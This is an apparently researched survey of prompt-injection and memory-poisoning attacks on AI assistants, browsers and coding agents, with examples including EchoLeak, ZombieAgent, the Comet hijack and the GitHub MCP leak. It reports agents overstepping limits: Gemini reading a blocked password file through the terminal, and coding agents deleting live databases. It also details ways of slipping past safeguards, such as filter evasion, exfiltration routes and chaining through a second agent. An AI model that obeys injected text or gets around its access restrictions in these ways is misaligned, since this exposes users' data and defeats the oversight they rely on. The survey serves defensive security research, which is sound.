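Tenable sent OpenAI the full details of the memory attack on 30 December 2024, after OpenAI had repeatedly directed it to the reporting site Bugcrowd. The log in Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* then lists six requests for an update up to mid-March 2025, and no replies. The advisory describes the flaw as unpatched. By November 2025, Tenable said it had worked with OpenAI to fix some of the seven vulnerabilities it had found, and that several still worked on GPT-5. Its published demonstration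 of the memory attack used the older GPT-4o.

In September 2025, another security company, Radware, reported to OpenAI an attack called ZombieAgent, which got around two more rules. By then, ChatGPT could connect to services such as Gmail through a feature called Connectors. The first rule barred ChatGPT from using memory in a chat where it had already used a connector, so that a malicious email could not cause it to save an entry. The second barred it from opening an attacker's web address that came from memory.

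According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, OpenAI had blocked only one order of events. ChatGPT could still read its memory and then use a connector, and a shared file could still write to memory. Radware's file planted two standing rules in memory. The first told ChatGPT to look for an email with a certain subject line whenever the user sent a message and to follow the instructions in it, and the second told it to save any sensitive information the user shared. The memory did not need to contain a forbidden address, because the addresses were in the email. An attacker could presumably change the instructions by sending a new email, much as Greshake's mock attacker could by updating a server.

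ChatGPT also refused to add data to an address, so Radware used prepared addresses that each stood for a single character, as Tenable had. The requests went out from OpenAI's servers, so the user's own app could not block them. Radware reports that an improved version succeeded every time but does not give the number of attempts. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack. In a separate demonstration, Radware altered a stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice.

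OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on 16 December 2025. According to a press report, *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT may now open a link from an email only if the link appears in a well-known public index or the user has supplied it. As with SpAIware, the fix blocks the route by which data leaves. Anthropic made a similar fix after a web page got Claude to spell out a user's name, home city and employer. Willison reports that Claude's page-fetching tool can no longer follow links inside pages it has fetched.

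### Gemini, Claude and attempts on real users

Google's Gemini has a comparable memory called Saved Info. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes how an injection could plant an entry there that makes Gemini promote a particular investment in later sessions. The paper relies on an earlier public demonstration and does not include its own. It rates the harm from such disinformation as minor for safety and negligible for privacy and money. Those ratings seem low, since the assistant could give slanted financial advice for months.

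Rehberger's experience with Anthropic in 2026 was much like his earlier one with OpenAI. He reported an attack on Claude's memory in March, and Anthropic closed the ticket as a safety issue and encouraged him to write to a separate address for model flaws. He says in Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* that he did so and never got a response. He also found Opus 4.7 more robust than earlier models.

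Cisco poisoned the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by using a malicious software package to alter its memory files, so the attack did not depend on persuading the model to save anything. The poisoned agent then recommended insecure ways of storing passwords and keys as if they were good practice. After Cisco reported the attack, Anthropic stopped putting user memories in Claude Code's system prompt, starting with version 2.1.50. A planted memory can still reach the model, but without the authority of the developer's instructions.

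These were all demonstrations by researchers, but companies have also tried memory attacks on real users through the "Summarize with AI" buttons described earlier. Microsoft (2026) found many such buttons whose links open an assistant with a prompt already filled in, including an instruction to remember a company as a trusted or preferred source. Tenable had found that ChatGPT submitted such a prompt automatically when the user clicked the link. Microsoft counts the buttons as attempts, so we don't know how many left a lasting entry in memory. Their purpose was advertising, not theft.

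### Why a fresh start hides the failure

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a web page can make ChatGPT leak private messages. She asks ChatGPT to summarize a planted page. It writes a good summary and also saves a memory planted by the page. No data has left the product yet, so if she judges only the reply, she records a pass. She then clears everything, including memory, so that one test doesn't affect the next, and asks an ordinary question in a new conversation. Nothing leaks because the planted memory has been deleted, and she records another pass.

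Each result is correct for the session she tested. But the leak happens only if a memory entry from the first session is still present in the second, and her reset deletes that entry, so repeating the tests would not reveal it. Testing in temporary chats would also miss the leak, because ChatGPT does not save memories from them.

Standard tests of agents often cover only attacks that succeed or fail within a single task. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 security test cases. The paper compares single-task attacks and attacks that persist in memory to two forms of cross-site scripting, an attack that runs hostile code in a website visitor's browser. In the reflected form, the code arrives with one request and affects that visit. In the stored form, the website saves the code and serves it again later.

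A test that keeps the stored memory also has to check what that memory does afterwards. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured three stages of the attack separately. A document had to cause a false memory to be stored, the product had to retrieve it in a later conversation, and the model had to act on it. The researchers removed the document before the second and third stages.

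GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false memories meant to change its conversation, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2%. Claude saved only 6.5% of the memories meant to change what an agent did. Across six models, a system that selected relevant memories retrieved the conversational ones at least 90% of the time when the later question was on a related subject, but at most 8% of the time when it was not. With all three stages combined, the attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of conversations on a related subject and at most 1% of conversations on an unrelated one. A tester who planted a memory about soft drinks and then asked about tax would almost certainly have missed the attack.

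The rates also depended on the harness. GPT-5.5 saved far fewer false memories when the researchers ran it in setups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's, so a figure for the model alone would not predict how a product behaves. The team repeated some of its attacks by hand on the live websites, where ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. This confirms that the flaw exists in real products, but it does not give a typical success rate because those attacks had already worked in the lab.

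Gadgil and colleagues had less success with the first stage. They found it difficult to use outside content to make Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex overwrite their own instruction files, although text already planted in those files could affect later sessions. Products differ in how easily a stranger can write to memory.

Even a tester who runs the second session and asks the right question may miss the failure. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a note telling it to name a certain company as the recipient in expense summaries. After the researchers delete the note and start a new session, the user asks for a routine summary. The agent's summary is complete and tidy but names the wrong company.

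Wang and colleagues tested OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with two models, on 288 cases of this kind. When an agent had retained a rule from outside content, it followed the rule in 59% to 76% of later tasks. In 56% of those tasks, it followed the rule, finished the user's task and showed no odd behaviour. These rates exclude cases where the agent retained nothing. The first task had also openly asked the agent to adopt a working convention, which made retention easier. In another experiment with Claude Code, the team put four unrelated sessions between the planted rule and the test. Among runs that had retained the rule at the start, the share that followed it fell only from 70% to 60% with GPT-5 and from 63% to 50% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

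## How do assistants that search private mail and files leak them?

An assistant that searches mail and files is exposed to attack because the mailbox already contains text that strangers wrote. A memory attack, by contrast, works only if the product saves a stranger's text.

### How outside text ends up beside private files

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for people who use Microsoft's office software at work. When an employee asks a question, the harness first retrieves material from their mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats (Ravia, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, 2025). Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

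Many such systems search by meaning. The software splits each document into chunks and uses a small model called an embedder to turn each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers. It does the same to the user's question, then compares the question's vector with each chunk's, usually by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. A value near 1 means the vectors point in almost the same direction, which usually means the texts are about the same thing. The software then adds the highest-scoring chunks to the input of the assistant's model. Microsoft has not published how Copilot's retrieval works, and Ravia assumes this design only to explain the attack.

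Similarity search ranks text by how closely it matches the question, regardless of who wrote it. If an employee asks about a planned merger, the best matches might be a confidential contract, a finance spreadsheet and an email from a stranger that mentions mergers. The employee has permission to read all three, so an ordinary access check allows them, and the model receives them together.

### One email to Copilot

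In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, built EchoLeak, a working demonstration of an attack on this arrangement, and reported it to Microsoft. The attack needed only one email, which could come from any address. The attacker had no account at the victim's company and could not query Copilot.

The email first had to turn up in a search. A short message is stored as a single vector, so only questions with vectors close to it would retrieve the message. Aim Labs therefore wrote a long email that the software would split into many chunks. Each part had a heading on a different office subject, such as staff induction or leave of absence, followed by the same instructions. The team had also considered garbling the text. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, swapping and adding characters cut a text's similarity to its original to as little as 0.7, which would spread the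 copies' vectors widely while a language model could still read the text. The plain headings were enough for Copilot to retrieve the email for questions on various topics, though Ravia gives no retrieval rate.

The first of Microsoft's several protections was a classifier, a program trained to spot prompt injections and stop them from reaching the model. Aim Labs got past it by addressing the instructions to the employee and never mentioning an AI or an assistant. Ravia thinks developers have too few examples of real injections to train such classifiers well. Injections are also hard to spot because an email asking someone to gather information is normal office mail until an assistant acts on it.

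The instructions made the model choose the most sensitive information in its input and add it to a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot removed outside links from its replies before showing them, but its filter recognised only the usual Markdown link format. It missed links with the address on a separate line, much like a footnote, which Markdown also allows. At this stage the attack worked if the employee clicked the link.

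Images can also use the footnote form, and the filter missed those too. A browser loads images automatically, so the employee no longer had to click anything. But Copilot's page had a content security policy, a list of the domains from which images may load, and the browser blocked the image because the attacker's server was not on it. Many of Microsoft's own domains were on the list, so Aim Labs searched them for a service that would fetch another address on request. It found one in SharePoint, which worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, and then one in Teams, which needed no invitation. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address. The list also included Bing, the domain that Varonis later used against Copilot.

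Copilot normally cites its sources, so a suspicious employee might still have traced the answer to the email. But the email contained an instruction not to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the citations.

Security researchers call an attack like this "zero-click" because the employee need not open the attacker's email or know that it exists. The employee does have to use Copilot, and Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, assume a victim who sometimes asks it for a summary of recent mail or for information about a project. The attack could take anything in the model's input at that moment, including the conversation so far and the files retrieved for the question, so the exposure depended partly on what the employee asked.

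Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source direct the model to trusted data without the user's consent. He compares it to a program with few privileges using those of a more powerful one, which is Hardy's confused deputy problem.

He also calls EchoLeak the first zero-click flaw in a major AI application, which is true only if "zero-click" is defined narrowly. Rehberger's Bing Chat attack had already leaked data through an image without a click, although the user had to have the attacker's page open. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot itself, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024. An email made Copilot search the inbox for private information and hide it in a link, but the user had to click the link. In a note on *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks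 seen in a dozen products.

### The repair, and whether anyone was harmed

According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft had begun repairs on its own servers by April 2025 and finished them in May. The flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of security flaws. In its advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, Microsoft said that it had fully mitigated the flaw and that users did not need to do anything. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Copilot now strips footnote-style links and embedded images from outside content.

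Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical). The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high), partly because it treated the damage as confined to the flawed component. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists both scores and an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that recorded no exploitation as of 14 June 2025. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Outsiders largely have to rely on Microsoft's account, because a victim would have seen at most a broken image.

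Reddy and Gujral worked from public information and did not reproduce the attack. Their paper includes a table of which defences would stop each step. They describe the entries in one sentence as results of "our tests", but say elsewhere that they ran no experiments, so the table is best read as informed opinion.

Copilot has had similar flaws since. Microsoft's advisory *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (4 June 2026) describes another in nearly the same words.

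### Other assistants, other ways in and out

Researchers have demonstrated comparable leaks in many other assistants. PromptArmor, a security company, reported one in Slack AI, which answers questions about a company's chat messages (*Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*), and another in an extension that puts ChatGPT in a sidebar beside a spreadsheet (*ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks*). Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a leak in Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads sources and then writes a report. *Invitation Is All You Need!* covers Google's Gemini assistants, and Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* describes an attack on the email app Superhuman. None of these accounts reports a real victim.

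| Product and date of report | Entry point | Data reached | Way out | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI, August 2024 | Message in a public channel | Secret key in a private channel | Link that the user must click | Slack announced a patch the day after publication |
| Gemini assistants, February 2025 | Calendar invitation, email or shared document | Emails, meetings, location, live video | Address opened in the browser, or a Zoom call | Google added confirmations, address checks and injection detectors |
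| ChatGPT's Deep Research, June 2025 | Email with hidden text | Name and address from an email in Gmail | Web request from OpenAI's servers | OpenAI fixed it by early August 2025 |
| Superhuman, January 2026 | Email | Dozens of other emails, some financial, legal or medical | Image request to Google Forms | Superhuman issued a fix |
| ChatGPT for Google Sheets, May 2026 | Imported spreadsheet with hidden text | 12 workbooks | Script running with the user's permissions | None reported by 27 May 2026 |

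Slack AI was harder for a stranger to reach than the others. The attacker had to belong to the same Slack workspace, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*. But the victim did not have to join the attacker's channel, or even know about it, because Slack AI searched every public channel. When the victim asked for the key, Slack AI retrieved both the private message that contained it and the attacker's instructions. It answered with a false error message and a link to log in again. The link's address contained the key, and the answer cited only the private channel.

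Slack at first told PromptArmor that its evidence was insufficient and that any member of a workspace is meant to be able to search public channels. The point about public channels was accurate but did not address the theft, since the stolen key was in a private channel. Slack AI also began searching uploaded files on the day of PromptArmor's first report. PromptArmor thought an outsider could therefore attack through a PDF uploaded by an employee, but it had not tested this.

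Deep Research resisted the most. It refused when Radware's first emails openly asked it to send personal details to an outside web address, and it refused again when Radware disguised the request. At one point it treated the address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. The researchers then asked the agent about its tools, learned that one could open web pages directly, and named that tool in the email. They also told the agent to retry after failures and to encode the details first, claiming that encoding would protect the data. Radware reports that the final version succeeded every time in repeated tests but does not say how many it ran.

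As with ZombieAgent, the request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored its employees' computers and network would not have seen it. Radware also found no check like url_safe on the addresses the agent could open.

In the Google Sheets attack, text in an imported sheet made ChatGPT run the attacker's script, which took the data without the model having to carry it. The script had the permissions the user had given the extension. It copied the open workbook, found a link in it to another spreadsheet, copied that, and continued until it had 12. PromptArmor had switched off automatic edits, so the extension should have requested approval before changing anything, but the script ran anyway. Pressing the stop button did not halt a script that had already started. PromptArmor reported the attack to OpenAI on 8 May 2026 and followed up twice, but had received only an automated reply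 when it published on 27 May. By then people had downloaded the extension more than 185,000 times.

### The lethal trifecta

Five days after EchoLeak became public, Willison (2025) argued in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can steal data when an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Each is an ordinary feature that users want, and a single tool can supply more than one. For example, a mail tool provides private data and lets anyone send the agent instructions.

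Because models cannot reliably tell whose instructions they are reading, Willison advises removing one of the elements altogether. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, and has said that even 99% is a failing grade in security. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past a filter, the chance that at least one of 100 emails gets through is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. With a filter that stops 99%, the chance is still about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, but an attacker who learns from failures, as Radware did, should do better than this.

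All six attacks fit the test when they are used to steal data. The Slack AI attacker was a member of the workspace, so "untrusted" has to include colleagues. ShadowLeak suggests that Willison overstates how "easily" an attacker can succeed, because Deep Research had all three elements and still refused several attempts. But the refusals depended on how Radware worded the email, and they only delayed the attack.

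Willison considers the route by which data can leave the easiest element to remove, and vendors have usually chosen to remove it, but recognising every such route is difficult. Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, which saves whatever data a web address contains. Salesforce's AgentForce trusted an expired domain, which researchers from Noma Security bought and used to collect leaked data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email to the user's own inbox without approval, but opening such a message loaded images from outside servers.

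An assistant can also leak data without using a web address. Particle.news' *Researchers Expose Gemini Calendar Data Leak via Malicious Invites* describes a later attack by Miggo Security in which an invitation made Gemini create a new calendar event containing summaries of private meetings. Anyone who could see the event could read the summaries. A tool that writes to a shared calendar, document or folder can therefore leak data, even if its developer considers it internal.

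Removing untrusted content would have stopped EchoLeak earlier in the chain. Reddy and Gujral propose that an assistant should answer from internal sources by default, use outside email only when the user explicitly asks for it, and never mix the two in one answer. No answer could then draw on both a stranger's email and the merger contract. But the assistant also could not compare a supplier's offer with the company's budget, which is the sort of work people buy it for.

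Some of the same researchers' attacks fall outside the trifecta because they stole nothing. In the Gemini demonstrations, Nassi, Cohen and Yair also deleted calendar events, switched off lights, turned on a boiler and opened the windows of an apartment. These attacks needed untrusted content and a tool that could act, but no private data and no way to send any out, so blocking every outgoing request would not have stopped them. The researchers rated the window attack severe because it could lead to a burglary. The Google Sheets script could also alter figures in a workbook, or cover ChatGPT's sidebar with a fake one that collected whatever the user typed. PromptArmor made Slack AI display a phishing link without using any private messages.

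David C's rule, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, does cover these cases. The sender of an invitation has no right to open the recipient's windows, so Gemini could not open them after reading the invitation. Google instead relied partly on asking the user to confirm sensitive actions. Its statement on the research called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed all 14 of their attacks working on their own accounts. The researchers estimated that Google's defences reduced the risk to between very low and medium.

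## How do attackers reach agents that browse and write code?

An assistant that searches mail can leak whatever its search returns. An agent in a web browser can reach much more, because the user may already be logged in to a bank, a mailbox and an employer's systems. The browser attaches those logins to the agent's requests, so the agent can click and type as the user without needing a password.

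A coding agent works on a developer's machine, often with the developer's permissions. It can read private source code and the keys that programs use to log in to cloud services. The harness also runs commands that the model writes, so a sentence on a web page the agent reads can cause a program to run on the machine.

### A Reddit comment and a one-time code

Perplexity's Comet browser has a built-in assistant. In July 2025, Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing its own agent, found that an attacker could take control of Comet through a Reddit comment.

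*Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes Brave's demonstration of an attack on Comet, Perplexity's browser. The researchers hid instructions behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment. When a user opened the post and clicked Comet's button for summarising the page, Comet passed the page's text to its model without separating it from the user's request, and the model followed the instructions. The agent opened the user's Perplexity account page and copied the email address. It then started a new login, which made Perplexity email a one-time code to that address. The user was logged in to Gmail, so the agent opened the mailbox and read the code. It then posted the address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment, where an attacker could collect them and take over the Perplexity account.

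The user was already logged in to Perplexity, which would normally have prevented a new login. The researchers got around this by adding a full stop to the end of the domain name. The browser treated the altered domain as a different site, where the existing login did not apply.

Perplexity released a fix two days after Brave's report, but Brave found the next day that it was incomplete. A later version passed Brave's test on 13 August, and Brave published its findings a week later. Further testing then showed that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again.

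In October, Brave showed that instructions could also be hidden in an image. Comet lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask about it. The researchers wrote instructions in faint blue on a yellow background, which a person would hardly notice. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib, reports that Comet extracted the words and passed them to the model along with the user's question. A filter that scans only a page's text would miss these instructions. The researchers suspected that Comet used ordinary text-recognition software, but they couldn't confirm this because Comet's code is not public.

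The same post covers Fellou, another browser with an agent. Fellou partly resisted hidden instructions but treated visible ones as trusted. The user only had to ask the agent to go to the attacker's site, without requesting a summary, because Fellou sent the site's content to its model on arrival. The attacks were all demonstrations. Brave had reported them to Fellou's maker in August and to Perplexity on 1 October, and its post of 21 October mentions no fix from either.

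### Why the separation between websites does not help

Since 1995, browsers have used a rule called the same-origin policy, which stops code from one origin (roughly, a site's address) from reading data that belongs to another. If someone has a bank's site open in one tab and a malicious site in another, code on the malicious site cannot read their bank balance.

The policy restricts the scripts that web pages run, but not the user, who can copy text from one tab into another. A browser agent needs the same freedom to compare prices in two shops or copy a flight time into a calendar. In the Comet attack, the agent opened Gmail, read the code and typed it into Reddit, all of which the user could have done by hand. The policy did not prevent this because no script from Reddit read anything from Gmail. The agent was again a confused deputy, this time with access to every site where the user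 was logged in.

University of Washington researchers examined how well seven AI browsers and extensions preserved this separation. Origo's *Súlyos biztonsági hibákat találtak népszerű böngészőkben* (2026) reports that they found four vulnerable: Comet, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Google's Chrome with Gemini, and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. Microsoft's Edge with Copilot, Brave's Leo and Firefox's AI Mode had stronger protection, although Firefox's assistant could also do the least. The researchers considered Claude for Chrome especially risky because, as an extension, it can insert code directly into web pages.

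Perplexity and OpenAI replied that the researchers had not demonstrated a complete attack. This is a reasonable objection to a claim about how easily criminals could succeed, but Brave had already shown a complete attack on Comet. Anthropic and Firefox did not respond, and the researchers described Google, Microsoft and Brave as constructive.

Chaikin and Sahib argue that a browser should keep its agent mode separate from ordinary browsing and give the agent only the access a task needs. An agent asked to summarise a Reddit post could not then open a mailbox. They also want the browser to ask the user before a sensitive action such as sending an email. Limiting access would have stopped the Comet attack when the agent first left Reddit. Access is harder to limit for a request such as "book the hotel from my sister's email", which requires both the mailbox and the hotel's site.

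### Attacks on ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, and within days people were posting successful prompt injections on social media. According to Fortune (2025), one user made a page's buttons secretly copy text to the clipboard. Atlas had a "logged out mode", in which the agent worked without access to the user's accounts, and a "Watch Mode", which was meant to keep the user's attention on the agent when it visited sensitive sites. Logged-out mode keeps the agent from reaching most of what an attacker would want to steal, but it also prevents the agent from answering email or ordering groceries.

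*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI also attacked Atlas itself, using a language model it trained to write injections. OpenAI trained this attacking model with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to whether its attempts succeed. The attacking model proposes an injection, and a simulator shows how Atlas's agent would respond, including the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot see. The attacking model revises the injection over several rounds before finalizing it.

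In one attack found this way, the user's inbox contained a malicious email. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and instead sent the chief executive a resignation letter in the user's name. OpenAI says some of the attacking model's strategies had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. It trained a new version of the agent's model to resist the attacks and strengthened the safeguards around it, but gives no figures for how much this helped. It expects that prompt injection, like online scams, will probably never be fully "solved".

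In August 2026, the security company Zenity presented another attack on Atlas at the Black Hat conference. The researchers asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter through a link posted on X. Hidden instructions on the newsletter's page sent the agent to WhatsApp Web, where the user was logged in, and made it message every contact, asking each one to sign up for the newsletter too. If the recipients also used Atlas to sign up, the attack could spread like the email worm that Greshake and colleagues sketched in 2023.

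Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reports that the researchers got past OpenAI's filters by avoiding English, because the filters detected threats only in English. The researchers also mixed their instructions with the user's real request and told the agent that it was in a test environment with fake WhatsApp users.

In a second experiment, Atlas added a tablet to the basket of a logged-in Amazon account and entered a new delivery address. OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing the purchase. The researchers then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to complete it, and Rufus did. They did not need a prompt injection against Rufus, because the request came from the customer's account. OpenAI's safeguards on Atlas did not cover another company's agent that could make the same purchase.

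Zenity found more than 20 flaws in browsers and extensions from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity, and considered OpenAI's Atlas the best protected of those it tested. Zenity had told OpenAI about the problem in January. The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it had released an update for the problem earlier in the year. OpenAI, which was due to retire Atlas on 9 August, said the protections also covered the browsing features of its new ChatGPT app.

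The security company LayerX used a less technical attack to get Atlas, Comet and other AI browsers to bypass their safeguards, according to *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026). LayerX wrote a web page with a game in which wrong answers win. When a user asked the agent to play, it learned to answer that two plus two is five. The game then sent the agent to a GitHub page and had it hand over the user's login details as the winning move. *BioShocking Attack Uses Fake Games To Hijack AI Browsers And Leak Data* (Harper) adds that the attack also worked on Claude's extension, and that only Atlas had a fix when the article was written.

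### Claude's browser extension

The security company Koi found a different way into Claude's Chrome extension, which had more than three million users. The extension accepted prompts from any address ending in claude.ai, a feature Anthropic had built for introducing new users to the product. One such address hosted software from Arkose Labs for checking that visitors are human. An old version of that software was still online and had a flaw that let other websites run code in it. Attackers could therefore send prompts to the extension without the model having to mistake a web page's text for an instruction.

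An attacker's page could load the old software in an invisible frame, run code there and send the extension a prompt. Claude received the prompt as though the user had typed it. The user only had to visit the page. In Koi's demonstration, the attack stole a token that gave lasting access to a Google account.

The instruction arrived as a message from the user, so training Claude to distrust web pages would not have prevented this attack. The mistake was in the extension's list of trusted addresses, so a tester with only a chat endpoint would not have found it. Koi reported the flaw on 26 December 2025. By mid-January Anthropic had restricted the extension to messages from the exact address of Claude's main site, and Arkose Labs fixed its software in February.

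That repair blocked one route of attack, but the extension still has to read web pages. The Free Press Journal reports LayerX's claim that attackers could still misuse the extension through instructions hidden on pages, even after a security update from Anthropic.

### From a public issue to private repositories

Developers often connect coding agents to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to tools such as databases, websites and files. An MCP server is a program written for a particular service, and any product that supports the standard can use it. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, GitHub publishes a server that connects an agent to a user's GitHub account, including private repositories.

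In May 2025, the Swiss company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack through this server. The company's *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories. Anyone can post an issue on a public repository, and the researchers posted one on the game's repository that contained instructions for an agent. They then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in the Claude Desktop app, to look at the game's open issues.

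Claude read the malicious issue and fetched information from the private repositories. It then put that information in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The pull request included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

The server worked as GitHub had designed it. The agent used the user's own permissions to read the private repositories and write to the public one. Invariant therefore argued that GitHub could not fix the problem by changing the server alone. Earlier attacks on MCP had relied on a malicious tool, but this one came through content that a trustworthy tool fetched.

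Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call by default, so a careful user could have stopped the attack. Invariant noted that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* said the flaw had "no obvious fix".

Invariant proposed a rule limiting agents to one repository per session. This would have stopped the leak, which required the agent to read from one repository and write to another. It would also block legitimate work across repositories, such as updating a program and its shared library together. Invariant sells software that enforces such rules, so it has a reason to prefer them, but a developer can get some of the same protection by giving the agent a GitHub token that covers fewer repositories.

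### Google's Antigravity and its known issues

Google released Antigravity, a code editor with built-in agents, in November 2025. It was based on Windsurf, an editor whose code Google had licensed. Rehberger had reported flaws to Windsurf that May, so he checked whether Antigravity had them too. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes five security problems, including the ones he had reported to Windsurf.

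By default, Antigravity let the model decide whether a command was safe enough to run without asking the developer. The models often refused to download and run a stranger's program, but with some effort Rehberger got both Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to do it. The refusals depended only on the model's judgement, and nothing in the harness enforced them. Antigravity also had no approval step for MCP tools. In one demonstration, the attacker's instructions came from a ticket in Linear, a service for tracking work. The instructions used invisible characters that Gemini can read, so a developer who checked the ticket would have seen nothing wrong.

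PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes a theft from start to finish. A developer asked Antigravity to follow an online guide for connecting to an Oracle product. In one-point type halfway down, the guide told the agent, Gemini, to collect passwords and code. The passwords were in a file that Antigravity's default settings barred Gemini from reading. When the file-reading tool was blocked, Gemini printed the file's contents with a terminal command, which Google's restriction did not cover.

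Gemini next put the passwords into a web address and had Antigravity's browser open it. The browser could visit only approved domains, but Google's default list included webhook.site, a service that lets anyone create an address and see the requests sent to it. PromptArmor had accepted all the recommended settings, but the attack required the developer to have turned on the browser tools. PromptArmor says it found three more leaks that did not need the browser.

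Google warned users about data theft when they first opened Antigravity. After researchers began to report flaws, it also published a page of "known issues", which included leaks and unwanted commands caused by prompt injection. *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* (Willison, 2025) notes that these issues did not qualify for Google's bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) and that Google was working on fixes. According to a Hacker News commenter who quoted the page, Google acknowledged that the agent was cautious with sensitive files but that "there's no enforcement".

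The exclusion has some justification, since a company gains little by paying for the same report many times. But it also changed how researchers behaved. PromptArmor published its attack while the product was still vulnerable, without first reporting it privately, reasoning that Google already knew about the risk.

The exclusion also had limits. *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (ndevtk, 2026) quotes a line from Google's page inviting reports of attacks that work with automatic command execution switched off. Pillar Security later found an injection that could run code even in Secure Mode, Antigravity's stricter setting. CyberScoop reports that Pillar told Google about the flaw on 6 January 2026, and that Google fixed it on 28 February and paid a bounty. Google treated this failure of its strict setting as a bug, but considered similar failures under the settings it recommended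 to new users a known risk.

### Agents that answer strangers, and attacks on real users

Some companies run agents on their public repositories, where a stranger can start an agent by opening an issue. Google had two agents on the repository for its Agent Development Kit. One analysed each new issue and posted a comment. The other could change code but ran only when an owner, member or collaborator on the project posted a specific command.

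Pillar Security wrote a GitHub issue that made the first agent post the command that starts the second agent. The second agent started because the first agent's account counted as a collaborator. The check confirmed which account had posted the command but didn't detect that a stranger had dictated it. According to The Hacker News' *Google Deletes 3 ADK AI Workflows After Malicious GitHub Issue* (2026), Pillar could then run its own code on the machine that hosted the second agent and steal the token for the agent's account.

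Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes how an issue on the repository for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, led to editor access to a whole Google Cloud project. One agent involved in the attack could run only commands that began with "git" or "gh", two standard code-management tools. But it could also write files, and git can run a program from a file, so the restriction did not stop the attack. Google deleted the agents' workflows in June 2026. The public evidence does not show what further access the stolen credentials could have given an attacker.

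The browser and coding attacks described so far were demonstrations, and the published accounts identify no victims, but criminals have also turned coding agents against real developers. In August 2025, the maintainers of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript software, disclosed that attackers had published malicious versions of it. On machines that installed one, the malware looked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon's Q and used the agent to help find files containing keys and passwords. It then posted stolen data in public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts. Because the malware was already running on the machine, it could prompt the agent as if it were the user, so the attackers did not need to hide instructions in a document.

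## Why do coding agents delete live data when nobody attacks them?

A month before the Nx attack, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database during ordinary work. Nine months later, an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted the live data of PocketOS, a small software company. Both deletions were accidents, and neither agent was following an attacker's hidden instructions. Both agents had working credentials that allowed them to delete the data.

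### Replit and SaaStr

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for software entrepreneurs. In July 2025 he was building an app for that community by vibe coding, in which a person describes an app in plain language and an AI system writes it. He used Replit, which sells this service to people who cannot program and also puts the finished app online. According to SaaStr, the work had taken more than 100 hours over nine days, and the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

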